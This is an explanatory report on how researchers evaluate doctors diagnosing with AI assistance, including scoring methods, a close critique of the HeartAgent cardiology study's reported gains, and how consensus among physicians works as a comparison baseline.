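# Evaluating clinician–AI collaboration in diagnosis: iterative review and physician consensus baselines

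## What does a study of clinicians diagnosing with AI compare?

In clinician–AI collaboration in diagnosis, a doctor diagnoses a patient with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and makes the final decision. Most of these systems are now large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply. To test whether the AI helps, researchers give doctors cases with a known answer, let some of them consult an AI, and compare the scores. In some recent experiments, the doctors can also question and correct the AI as they work, and their results are compared with those of a small unaided team that gives one joint answer per case. *HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used both methods in cardiology.

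### Ranked lists and how researchers score them

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Sudden chest pain with breathlessness and heavy sweating, for example, may come from a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) or an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery). The order matters because the blood-thinning drugs that help with a heart attack can kill a patient with a dissection.

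A diagnostic agent produces a list of possible diagnoses with reasons, and may call other programs or search the literature to do so. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) introduces PULSE, a diagnostic agent for hormonal diseases. Its language model reads the case eight times and proposes diagnoses each time. PULSE then merges synonyms, keeps the ten strongest candidates, looks up medical abstracts on each, summarises the information relevant to the patient, and writes a final ranked list.

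In an invented case, a 61-year-old man arrives with tearing chest pain that runs through to his back, and his blood pressure is higher in one arm than in the other. A scan later shows an aortic dissection, which the study treats as the correct answer, or reference diagnosis. A doctor who has only the early findings lists heart attack, aortic dissection and pulmonary embolism, in that order.

The doctor is wrong by top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first entry, but right by top-3 accuracy, because the dissection is among the first three. Other cut-offs work the same way. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, scored lists at every cut-off from one to ten, and Huang and colleagues asked for one main diagnosis and three alternatives, which gives a top-4 figure.

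Top-1 accuracy can be much lower than accuracy across a doctor's whole list of diagnoses. One junior specialist in the PULSE study put the right diagnosis first in 14.6% of cases and included it among their four diagnoses in 63.4%. AI help can also change the two measures by different amounts. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, trainees' accuracy on brain tumour cases rose from 48.0% to 58.8% for the main diagnosis and from 62.5% to 81.1% for the top three. Advice that reminds a doctor of a forgotten diagnosis will tend to raise top-3 accuracy, whereas better ranking of a list that already includes the right answer can only raise top-1 accuracy.

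Some researchers grade the reasoning as well. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, considered accuracy alone a shallow measure and adapted a grid from research on clinical reasoning, in which the doctor writes down three candidates, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same scheme, which has 19 points. The invented answer might score like this:

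| Part of the answer | Points available | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three plausible candidates | 3 | 3 |
| Findings in favour of each | 6 | 5 |
| Findings against each | 6 | 4 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 | 1 (plausible, but not the best answer) |
| Next steps | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 15 (79%) |

The same answer therefore scores 0% on top-1 accuracy, 100% on top-3 accuracy and 79% on the rubric. If an AI then persuades the doctor to put the dissection first, top-1 accuracy on this case rises from 0 to 100%, top-3 accuracy doesn't change, and the score on the rubric rises by one rubric point, from 79% to 84%. Everett and colleagues report "diagnostic accuracy" of 85% and 82% with AI against 75% without, but these are average rubric scores, not the percentage of cases in which doctors named the right disease.

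### Three conditions and the differences between them

A complete comparison includes clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians with AI. Goh and colleagues tested all three in one trial. They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases, randomising half to use GPT-4 with their usual reference sources and half to use the usual sources only. They also ran GPT-4 alone on the same cases. The median scores were 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

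Comparing clinicians with AI against clinicians alone measures the effect of providing the tool. In this trial the difference was about 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which shows no clear effect. Comparing the AI alone against clinicians alone shows which does better on these cases, and the AI led by 16 points. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, warn against treating such a lead as a forecast of what doctors would gain from the tool, because any benefit depends on how the person receiving the advice behaves, and a test of the algorithm alone leaves that person out. Comparing clinicians with AI against the AI alone shows whether the clinicians improve on the AI's answers or make them worse.

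A study can find a gain on one of these differences and a loss on another. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. There is much less pooled evidence on LLMs in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, of which two could be pooled on accuracy. Clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the result is compatible with either a large fall or a large rise in accuracy.

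What counts as a clinician working "alone" also varies between studies. The control physicians in Goh's trial could use Google and UpToDate, a clinical reference service. McDuff and colleagues measured their baseline before the clinicians had opened any tool. An AI has more room to improve on the baseline without tools.

Studies also differ in who supplies the unaided answers. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared separate groups, with 44 participants working without AI and 53 with it. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* instead had the same 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose 40 cases, read an LLM's suggestions and diagnose the cases again. This design removes the risk that one group contained better doctors, but the answer with AI always comes second.

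The effect of an AI tool may also change as doctors get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of seeing an algorithm's advice for the first time from its effect on someone who has had it for every earlier decision. A one-hour session with an unfamiliar system measures something close to the first effect. With practice, doctors may come to trust the advice too much, or learn when to ignore it. Their unaided work may change as well, so if a study alternates cases with and without AI for the same doctor, the AI may already have influenced how the doctor handles the unaided cases. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 dealt with such changes.

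### When the AI's opinion arrives

In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the AI's opinion before making an assessment. In an AI-second workflow, the clinician commits to an answer, then sees the AI's opinion and may revise. In a concurrent workflow, the clinician sees the AI's output alongside the case material. In iterative review, the clinician can instruct, question and correct the AI over several turns before giving a final diagnosis.

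Radiologists have had similar labels for some time. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* distinguishes AI as first reader, second reader and concurrent reader, and Huang and colleagues use "serial" for what this report calls AI-second. Iterative review refers to the amount of exchange rather than the order, so it can be combined with any of the other arrangements. Everett and colleagues, for instance, assigned 70 physicians to an AI-first or an AI-second workflow and then invited both groups to discuss the case freely with the system. The exchange can be short, as it was for clinicians using AMIE, the Google model that McDuff and colleagues tested, who asked an average of about three questions.

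### Vignettes, stored records and live patients

A vignette is a prepared, written description of a patient's case. Goh and colleagues chose six from a collection of 105, all based on actual patients, and reworded phrases that would give the answer away, such as replacing the Latin name of a rash with "purple, red, lacy rash". Vignettes give every participant the same facts, and the researchers know the correct diagnosis. But somebody else has already interviewed and examined the patient and chosen the relevant tests, which is a good part of diagnosing. Everett and colleagues add that LLMs learn from text that includes structured vignettes, so the format may favour the AI.

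Real records that doctors read afterwards are messier and closer to practice. A complete record often contains the diagnosis, so researchers have to cut it off at the right point. Huang and colleagues supplied only what was available at the first clinical encounter for their 82 cases. But a record holds only what the treating doctors thought to ask and write down, and nobody can ask the patient another question. Simulated consultations partly restore the chance to ask questions. Physicians in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* had the right diagnosis in their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.

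In studies with live patients, the decision has consequences, and the true diagnosis may take months to emerge or never emerge. Such studies are rare. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 of the studies using real patient data were prospective randomised trials.

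### Physicians as comparator and physicians as judges

A group of physicians can serve as a study's comparator or as its reference panel. Researchers compare the comparator group's unaided answers with those of clinicians using AI, while the reference panel decides what the correct answer is. The word "consensus" often describes both groups, because either may settle its answers that way. In the PULSE study, an expert consensus set the reference diagnosis, with support from laboratory, tissue or genetic tests, and 17 other physicians of varying seniority supplied the human scores. In HeartAgent, two cardiologists working by consensus were the comparator, and three experts wrote the reference answers.

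A comparator can be wrong. If two doctors serving as the comparator agree on a heart attack in the invented case, the study marks their joint answer as an error, however senior they are. If a reference panel agreed on a heart attack, the study would score that diagnosis as correct, and a clinician who spotted the dissection with the AI's help would be marked wrong. If one group served as both comparator and reference panel, it would score 100% by definition, and no assisted clinician could beat it.

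In some studies of live patients, the treating clinician's diagnosis also serves as the correct one. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which the clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's list 84.2% of the time and at the top of it 60.9% of the time. Because the clinicians had access to the list when they chose, these percentages measure agreement rather than top-n accuracy, and a clinician who accepts a wrong suggestion raises them. Under the reporting guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, researchers should therefore state whether the people setting the reference knew the AI's output and, separately, whether the human readers in the comparison knew the AI's output or the reference.

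### What else can sit inside the difference

Even with a sound reference and a separate comparator, the "with AI" and "without AI" conditions rarely differ only in the AI. They may also differ in how long doctors spend on each case. Goh and colleagues gave both groups the same hour, and the group with the model spent slightly less time per case, so extra time can hardly have improved its results. In a before-and-after study, doctors give the assisted answer after already spending time on the case, and a second look may correct some errors even without AI. Discussion between colleagues can also affect the comparison, because when two doctors must agree on one answer, one may catch what the other missed. This effect roughly cancels out when both sides work in pairs, but when only one side does, it becomes part of the result and can either hide or inflate a benefit of the AI.

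How answers are scored can also affect the comparison. Clinicians in McDuff's study listed a median of six diagnoses unaided and eight with AMIE, and a longer list has more chances of containing the right one. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote a plan, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise. Some wrote only "no change" or a short addition, and an automated step expanded those notes into full plans before grading. Gemini 3 Flash, the Google model that produced the recommendations, did part of the expanding. The step was meant to preserve the physicians' wording, but it was another difference between the answers with and without AI, because only those with AI went through it.

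The doctor in the invented case could be marked wrong without AI and right with it for several reasons. The doctor may have moved the dissection to first place in the assisted round because the agent pointed out the unequal blood pressures, because the doctor noticed them on rereading the notes, or because a colleague mentioned them. Or the doctor may have written "aortic emergency" both times, and the grader gave credit only to the answer with the fuller explanation. The results table would record all of these the same way.

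## What did the HeartAgent study do, and what do its figures show?

In the HeartAgent study, published in March 2026, two cardiologists diagnosed 100 hospital cases and scored higher when they could consult an AI agent than without one. Zhou and colleagues report a 26.9% gain in diagnostic accuracy in their abstract, but in their results section 26.9% is the gain in the quality of explanations, and the gains in accuracy are smaller. It is also unclear what the researchers counted as one correct answer, and whether the gains are percentage points or relative increases.

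### How HeartAgent reaches a diagnosis

HeartAgent uses one language model in four roles. The specialist predictor reads the case and drafts a list of heart conditions, with the findings that support each one. The generalist examiner then suggests explanations from outside cardiology, while the specialist reviewer corrects the draft and adds heart conditions that the predictor missed. The predictor reassesses all the candidates, drops the weak ones and ranks the rest. Finally, a reference checker searches textbooks and guidelines for passages that support the findings on the list.

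The model can also use other programs. Some turn ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), heart ultrasound scans and laboratory tables into text. Others calculate standard risk scores or search Wikipedia, medical abstracts, 109 guidelines and 10 textbooks. Another finds the five most similar patients in a collection of 4,000 earlier hospital notes and returns their confirmed diagnoses. The researchers made sure that no test patient was also in that collection.

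One of the study's published cases shows how the roles work together. A 66-year-old woman had diabetes, a long history of chest pain, and kidneys that leaked large amounts of protein. The predictor listed restrictive cardiomyopathy (a stiffening of the heart muscle), ischaemic cardiomyopathy (damage from a poor blood supply), systemic amyloidosis (a build-up of abnormal protein in several organs) and hypertensive heart disease. The reviewer proposed deleting hypertensive heart disease and adding three other heart conditions. The generalist examiner added two complications of diabetes, one affecting the kidneys and one the nerves. After the final check, the list began with amyloidosis, restrictive cardiomyopathy and diabetic kidney disease, the same three diagnoses the study's experts had chosen.

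The generalist examiner suggested the diabetic kidney disease. When the researchers removed that role, top-3 accuracy on 200 hospital records fell from 60.0% to 53.0%, the largest drop for any single component with the language model that the cardiologists later used. Two heart specialists may also most need suggestions from outside cardiology, but Zhou and colleagues do not say which kinds of diagnosis the pair gained.

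Clinicians can use the references to check the agent's reasoning, but a missing reference is weak evidence that a statement is wrong. In a sample of 571 supporting statements, the checker found references for 412, and reviewers judged 381 of those references sound (92%). It found none for the other 159 statements, but 96 of them were correct.

In the experiment with clinicians, HeartAgent ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, because data rules did not allow commercial systems to process the hospital records. The researchers also ran HeartAgent on GPT-5 and three other commercial models, using 30 published cases that had no such restriction. On average, top-3 accuracy was 22.7% higher with HeartAgent than with the same models alone.

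### Two cardiologists and 100 records

The records came from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers prepared 200 of them for testing. These averaged almost 1,200 words and covered 56 types of heart disease. Three experts read each case and wrote down three diagnoses, with the findings that support each one. For the experiment with clinicians, the researchers drew 100 cases at random while keeping a spread of disease categories.

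The HeartAgent study scored the agent alone, the two cardiologists without it, and the two cardiologists with it. The cardiologists answered jointly and could consult medical references and professional guidelines. Because the consensus came from only two people, their score is weak evidence of how cardiologists in general would perform.

When the pair used the agent, they worked by iterative review. They gave it instructions and asked it questions, and it responded with diagnoses, explanations and supporting evidence. Zhou and colleagues don't mention a limit on the number of turns or a script for the conversation.

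The HeartAgent paper describes only one case in detail. The agent's three leading diagnoses were a heart attack, Takotsubo syndrome (a temporary weakening of the heart muscle, often after a shock) and acute pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). Its explanation included a recent source of acute stress. Because of this, the cardiologists ranked Takotsubo syndrome first, which was correct. The paper does not give their unaided diagnosis for this patient, so they might have reached the same one without the agent.

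### The results and the number in the abstract

On their own, the cardiologists scored 0.650 for top-3 accuracy and the agent scored 0.597. The quality of their explanations was closer, at 0.554 and 0.534. For the pair with the agent, the text gives only the gains over the pair alone:

- 21.7% in top-1 accuracy
- 12.3% in top-3 accuracy
- 26.9% in top-1 explanation quality
- 22.7% in top-3 explanation quality

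The abstract and introduction report gains of 26.9% in "diagnostic accuracy" and 22.7% in "explanatory quality". If the list in the results section is right, both figures measure explanations, and the abstract contains no figure for accuracy.

The mistake is probably in the abstract, since the results section names all four measures and the discussion also refers to a large gain in top-1 accuracy. But it could be in the results section, because 26.9% is also a possible gain in accuracy. A rise from 52 to 66 correct first diagnoses, for example, would be a relative gain of that size. The paper contains at least one other misprint, since it gives a simpler method's accuracy as 0.421, which falls outside the reported confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.511. Until the researchers correct the discrepancy, it is safer to cite the gain in accuracy as 21.7% for top-1 and 12.3% for top-3.

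Accuracy and explanation quality can also rise for different reasons. A language model scored the explanations by comparing the findings offered in support of each diagnosis with the findings the experts had listed. The paper cites earlier work from the same group for this method. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided the number of correct explanations by the total number of explanations.

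An "explanation" in these studies is usually a short extract from the patient's record, such as "worsening dyspnea" (breathlessness). HeartAgent produces lists of such extracts automatically. If the total in the formula is the number of findings on the experts' list, cardiologists who adopt the agent's list could score higher than those who write only the findings that decided the case, even if both groups understood the patient equally well. Some of the gain in explanation quality may therefore reflect more complete note-taking.

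### One correct diagnosis per case, or three?

Zhou and colleagues define top-3 accuracy in the usual way, by counting cases. With 100 cases, the result should be a multiple of 0.01. The cardiologists' 0.650 would be 65 cases, but the agent's 0.597 would be an impossible 59.7.

The agent's score does fit 179 correct answers out of 300. The experts wrote three diagnoses for each of the 100 cases, so the graders may have counted correct diagnoses instead of correct cases. Several other details in the paper support this inference.

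One chart shows how many cases had two or three correct diagnoses, so the graders evidently marked each diagnosis separately. On the 30 published cases, HeartAgent's top-3 accuracy was 0.556 with two of the language models. That matches 50 correct diagnoses out of 90, and no whole number of cases out of 30 gives the same score. The confidence intervals are also narrow for the number of cases. On the 200 hospital records, the agent scored 60.0%, with an interval of 3.8 percentage points on either side. A sample of 600 separate answers would give about 3.9 points, while 200 would give about 6.8.

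The group had also used this kind of scoring in *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models*, where Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) defined diagnostic accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of diagnoses. The HeartAgent study includes that paper's method among the systems it compares.

Some evidence counts against this reading. In the table showing how HeartAgent performs with parts removed, nine of the 18 scores don't correspond to a whole number of diagnoses out of 600. Those scores may be averages from bootstrapping, in which researchers repeatedly redraw the cases at random and score each new sample. Zhou and colleagues calculated the averages in their 2025 paper this way, with 200 redraws. If 60 of 100 cases were correct, the bootstrap average could be 0.597, in which case the stated definition would be accurate.

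The two rules can give different scores for the same answer. Suppose the experts listed aortic dissection, heart attack and pulmonary embolism for the invented patient with tearing chest pain, and a doctor answered heart attack, dissection and pericarditis. If dissection were the right diagnosis, the doctor would get full marks under the stated definition, but only two out of three if each diagnosis counted separately.

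If the graders counted diagnoses, the cardiologists' score of 0.650 means they matched 195 of the experts' 300 diagnoses, or almost two per case on average. Those matches could have come from as few as 65 cases or from all 100. The score would not be comparable with top-3 accuracy in studies that count cases, such as the one by McDuff and colleagues. The comparison between the HeartAgent study's three conditions would still hold, as long as the graders applied the same rule to each. Under either rule, the score measures agreement with the experts' answers, which may contain errors.

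### Percentage points or relative gains?

The results section describes the four gains as "absolute improvements", which normally means percentage points. Top-3 accuracy would then rise from 0.650 to 0.773, or from 195 to 232 diagnoses out of 300. But 12.3% also fits a relative gain, from 0.650 to 0.730, or from 195 to 219 diagnoses.

For top-1 accuracy, the 21.7% figure fits the arithmetic better as a relative gain than as a gain in percentage points. There are only 100 first-ranked diagnoses, whichever scoring rule the graders used, so a gain in percentage points should be a whole number unless it comes from bootstrap averages. A relative gain of 21.7% fits a rise from 23 to 28, 46 to 56, 60 to 73 or 69 to 84 correct first diagnoses, so the gain would be between 5 and 15 percentage points.

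| Measure | Cardiologists alone | Stated gain | With the agent, if the gain is in points | With the agent, if the gain is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | not given in the text | 21.7% | 21.7 points higher | 5 to 15 points higher |
| Top-3 accuracy | 0.650 | 12.3% | 0.773 | 0.730 |
| Top-1 explanation quality | not given in the text | 26.9% | 26.9 points higher | depends on the starting score |
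| Top-3 explanation quality | 0.554 | 22.7% | 0.781 | 0.680 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues use relative percentages without labelling them. They report that removing the generalist examiner reduced accuracy by an average of 9.5% across three language models. The drops were 7.0, 5.8 and 4.0 percentage points, which average 5.6 points, and the 9.5% is the average of the relative drops. The abstract's improvement of "over 36%" on the MIMIC records must also be relative, because HeartAgent scored about 60% there and the basic prompting method about 40%.

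On the other hand, the researchers wrote "absolute" for the experiment with clinicians and not for those other results, which suggests they meant something different by it. The text alone does not settle the question, but readers can check the chart of the collaboration results, where the bar for top-3 accuracy with the agent should be near 0.77 on one reading and near 0.73 on the other.

Whether the gains are in percentage points or relative also affects how well the figures support the researchers' explanation of how the agent helped. They attribute the large gain in top-1 accuracy to the agent's help in picking out the most probable diagnosis. If top-1 accuracy rose by 21.7 percentage points and top-3 accuracy by 12.3, better ranking looks like a large part of the benefit. If the gains are relative, top-1 accuracy may have risen from 46% to 56% and top-3 accuracy from 65% to 73%. Those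 gains of 10 and 8 points are too similar to support the explanation.

### What the paper leaves out

Whichever reading is right, the pair scored higher on these records with the agent than without it. The reason is less clear because Zhou and colleagues report little about how the sessions ran. They refer to a single team of two physicians, which suggests that the same pair worked in both conditions, but they do not confirm this. They also do not give the order of the conditions or the time between them. If the pair answered each case alone and then returned to it with the agent, they had a second look as well as the AI's advice. If they used the agent first, they may have remembered its suggestions when they worked alone, and the study would then understate the benefit.

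The paper also omits the number of turns, the time per case and the transcripts. The cardiologists may have challenged the agent repeatedly, or they may have read its first list and accepted most of it. The scores don't show which of these very different kinds of collaboration took place. McDuff and colleagues, by contrast, reported that clinicians spent an average of 7.3 minutes revising their lists with AMIE and 7.2 minutes with search engines and other standard resources, so extra time is unlikely to explain AMIE's advantage over search.

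It is also unclear whether the cardiologists and the agent had the same information. The MIMIC test set included ECG and heart ultrasound data as well as written notes, and HeartAgent has tools for reading both. But the paper describes the material for the clinician experiment as 100 "clinical notes". If the cardiologists saw only the notes, the agent may have given them test findings they lacked when working alone.

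Two experts graded the diagnoses by hand. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the graders knew which answers came from the assisted pair, which could influence whether they counted a synonym or a less specific diagnosis as a match. The paper credits three of its authors with annotating and evaluating the data but does not say whether either of the tested cardiologists was one of the three. A cardiologist who had helped write the reference answers would have an advantage with or without the agent, and the agent would have less room to improve the score.

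Another cardiology study, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, controlled for some of these problems. General cardiologists assessed real patients' data from a centre for inherited heart disease. The researchers randomised the cardiologists to work with or without AMIE and counterbalanced the conditions so that effects such as order would not favour one side. With AMIE, the cardiologists received a full written assessment and could discuss the case with the system. The subspecialists who evaluated the answers did not know which came from cardiologists working with AMIE.

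The HeartAgent paper gives no confidence interval or statistical test for the difference between the cardiologists with and without the agent, although it gives both for HeartAgent against other AI methods. Readers cannot calculate a proper test because the paper does not report how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose the cardiologists went from 65 correct cases to 73 with the agent. If they gained eight cases and lost none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 100 experiments if the agent had no effect. If they gained 20 and lost 12, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in five. McDuff and colleagues do report these counts. With AMIE, clinicians added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11.

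## How strong a comparator is a consensus of physicians?

Two physicians who agree on a joint answer will usually score higher than a single physician, so AI-assisted clinicians face a harder test when the baseline is a pair. How much harder depends on how the pair resolves disagreements and how often both physicians make the same mistake. The two cardiologists in the HeartAgent study answered by consensus, which can mean several quite different procedures.

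### How a group settles on one answer

In open discussion, the physicians talk through the case until they agree. The main advantage is that anyone who has noticed something can explain it to the others. The main weakness is that rank can affect the answer. If a junior doctor always defers to a senior one, the joint answer is the senior doctor's, and the study has tested only one person. Discussion can also create shared errors, because the first diagnosis proposed aloud may influence how the others interpret the findings.

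Two physicians can instead answer separately, and a third person or a discussion settles only the cases where they differ. Writing the answers down first stops the senior physician from influencing the other's initial answer, although rank may still decide the disputed cases. But if both physicians make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case.

A majority vote gives every member equal weight, so seniority doesn't matter as long as the votes are secret. Equal weighting is a drawback if one member is better than the rest. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group judgement, often favours weighting each vote by the member's reliability, but a study can do this only if it has an earlier record of each physician's reliability. No voting system can correct a mistake that most members share.

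A vote on first choices also ignores the rest of each doctor's list. Researchers can use the whole list by giving a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place, and then ranking the diagnoses by their totals. Three doctors might answer like this for the invented patient with tearing chest pain, who has an aortic dissection:

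| Doctor | First (1 point) | Second (1/2 point) | Third (1/3 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heart attack | Aortic dissection | Pulmonary embolism |
| B | Pericarditis | Aortic dissection | Heart attack |
| C | Pulmonary embolism | Aortic dissection | Pericarditis |

A vote on first choices produces a three-way tie between wrong answers. In the pooled list, dissection has 1.5 points and each of the others has 1.33, so the group gets the case right even though no member ranked dissection first. The result depends on the weights. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* also tests a steeper rule, under which second place earns a quarter of a point and third place a ninth. Under that rule, dissection would come last, with 0.75 points against 1.11 for each of the others. Pooling gives no extra weight to senior doctors unless the researchers add it. It also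 can't recover a diagnosis that nobody listed.

In a Delphi process, members answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, often over several rounds. Anonymity hides who is senior, but people may still move towards the majority view without learning anything new about the patient. Agreement in the last round can therefore reflect conformity as well as evidence, and an error that was common in the first round may be nearly universal by the end.

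### The arithmetic of two or three opinions

Suppose two physicians each diagnose 60% of cases correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), both are wrong in 16%, and only one is right in the remaining 48%.

The value of the discussion depends on those split cases. If the right member prevails half the time, the pair gains 24 points from them and scores 60%, which is no better than one doctor. If the right member prevails three quarters of the time, the pair scores 72%. Even a pair that always recognised the better answer would reach only 84%, unless the conversation led them to a diagnosis that neither had thought of. For two equally skilled physicians, the general formula is

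pair's accuracy = p + s × (q − 1/2)

where p is each physician's accuracy alone, s is the share of cases on which they split, and q is how often the right one prevails.

Three such physicians who vote on whether a proposed diagnosis is right are less accurate than a pair that argues well. All three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. Voting works better when physicians can name any disease, because those who are wrong may name different ones. If wrong answers never matched, the 28.8% of cases with one right physician and two wrong ones would be three-way ties instead of wrong majorities. Breaking those ties at random would raise the group's accuracy to 74.4%.

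Real physicians don't make independent errors. They may have had similar training, and in a study they all read the same notes, with the same gaps. Suppose each doctor is right 60% of the time, but in half of the cases they are either all right or all wrong, and only in the other half are their errors independent. Two doctors are then both right in 48% of cases, and exactly one is right in only 24%, so there are far fewer cases in which one could correct the other through discussion.

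| Joint answer | Independent errors | Errors shared in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, right member prevails in half of splits | 60% | 60% |
| Pair, right member prevails in three quarters of splits | 72% | 66% |
| Pair, right member always prevails | 84% | 72% |
| Three doctors, right-or-wrong vote | 64.8% | 62.4% |

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, measured this kind of loss. Participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Combining their answers by majority vote raised accuracy to 70.5%. If their errors had been independent, accuracy would have risen to 75.6%, so the vote achieved only about a third of that gain.

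### Does pooling physicians work?

Pooling several people's lists of possible diagnoses gives the largest gains. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students solve cases on their own. Individuals had the right diagnosis in their top three 62.5% of the time. Compared with individuals, pooling two people's lists raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and pooling five raised it by 17.8. Groups of nine reached 85.6%.

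A gain of 12.5 points is close to what the formula gives for two doctors with independent errors, if the one who is right prevails about three quarters of the time. Top-3 scoring makes such a gain easier, because a pooled list has room for both doctors' ideas and is likely to be fuller than the list of someone who entered only one diagnosis. Longer lists don't explain the whole effect, since groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points when Barnett and colleagues allowed each person one diagnosis and the group one answer.

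Two doctors from outside a field may be a stronger comparator than one doctor from inside it. On 166 cases in a participating specialist's own field, the specialists had the right diagnosis in their top three 66.3% of the time, while pairs of people from other fields did so 77.7% of the time. Researchers who want a demanding baseline might gain more by adding a second opinion than by recruiting someone more specialised, at least on teaching cases like these. But most of the participants were still in training, and about a fifth were medical students.

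A consensus baseline is not a stand-in for the best available doctor, because a group can beat its average member without beating its best one. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that pooled readings of spine images generally beat the average reader, but beat the best reader in the group only when the readers were similarly skilled. If two physicians of unequal skill are right 80% and 50% of the time, and they settle disagreements by a coin toss, the pair will be right 65% of the time, which is 15 points below the better physician.

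An important limit of this evidence is that the doctors in these groups never spoke to each other. Barnett and colleagues assembled the groups from answers that people had already submitted, and *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) also simulated groups of general practitioners. Barnett and colleagues describe the research comparing individual with collaborative diagnosis as limited. Two cardiologists who discuss a case may therefore not gain the same 12.5 points as two pooled lists. They might do better, because they can explain their reasons, or worse, because one can talk the other out of a correct diagnosis.

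### Adding a language model to the pool

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, applied the same method to mixed groups of physicians and LLMs. They took 40,762 ranked lists that physicians had submitted for 2,133 cases on the same platform, and asked each of five LLMs for its five most probable diagnoses in every case. A computer matched synonyms, weighted each source by its past accuracy and added up the points.

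One physician combined with one LLM did better than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's performance more than adding another physician did. Even the weakest model, which scored below the average physician, generally helped a little.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to people and models making different mistakes. An LLM left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had included it, most often in first place. The LLMs also agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when they were wrong. Like similar doctors, five models that share their errors add less to a pool than their individual scores suggest.

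The models in the study included GPT-4 and Llama 2. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses, so physicians have fewer to catch. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues think their gains are probably an upper limit on what clinics would see. The most important limitation is that no physician in the analysis saw a model's answer. The results show that physicians' and models' answers contain complementary information, but not that a doctor who reads a model's list will pick out the useful parts.

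Some researchers see that as a reason to keep the judgements separate. In a "hybrid confirmation tree", a doctor and an AI answer independently, and a second doctor decides only if they disagree. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote of the three. If each were right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the tree would be right 64.8% of the time and need the second doctor in 48% of cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares such a tree with people who receive AI advice with explanations, and favours independent aggregation.

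Physicians' lists of possible diagnoses can also help a model. *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases* (Lam et al., 2025) tested LLMs and resident physicians on 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The models ranked the right diagnosis first more often when they were given the pooled lists of several physicians. A single physician's list helped less reliably, sometimes improving a model's answer and sometimes making it worse.

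### What a pair can and can't stand for

A consensus baseline can change the verdict on an AI tool. If a doctor scores 60% alone and 68% with the AI, the tool looks useful. But the assisted doctor still scores four points below a pair of doctors who reach 72% together, although the AI has helped just as much. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first addresses whether a doctor should have the tool, and the second addresses whether the tool can replace another doctor.

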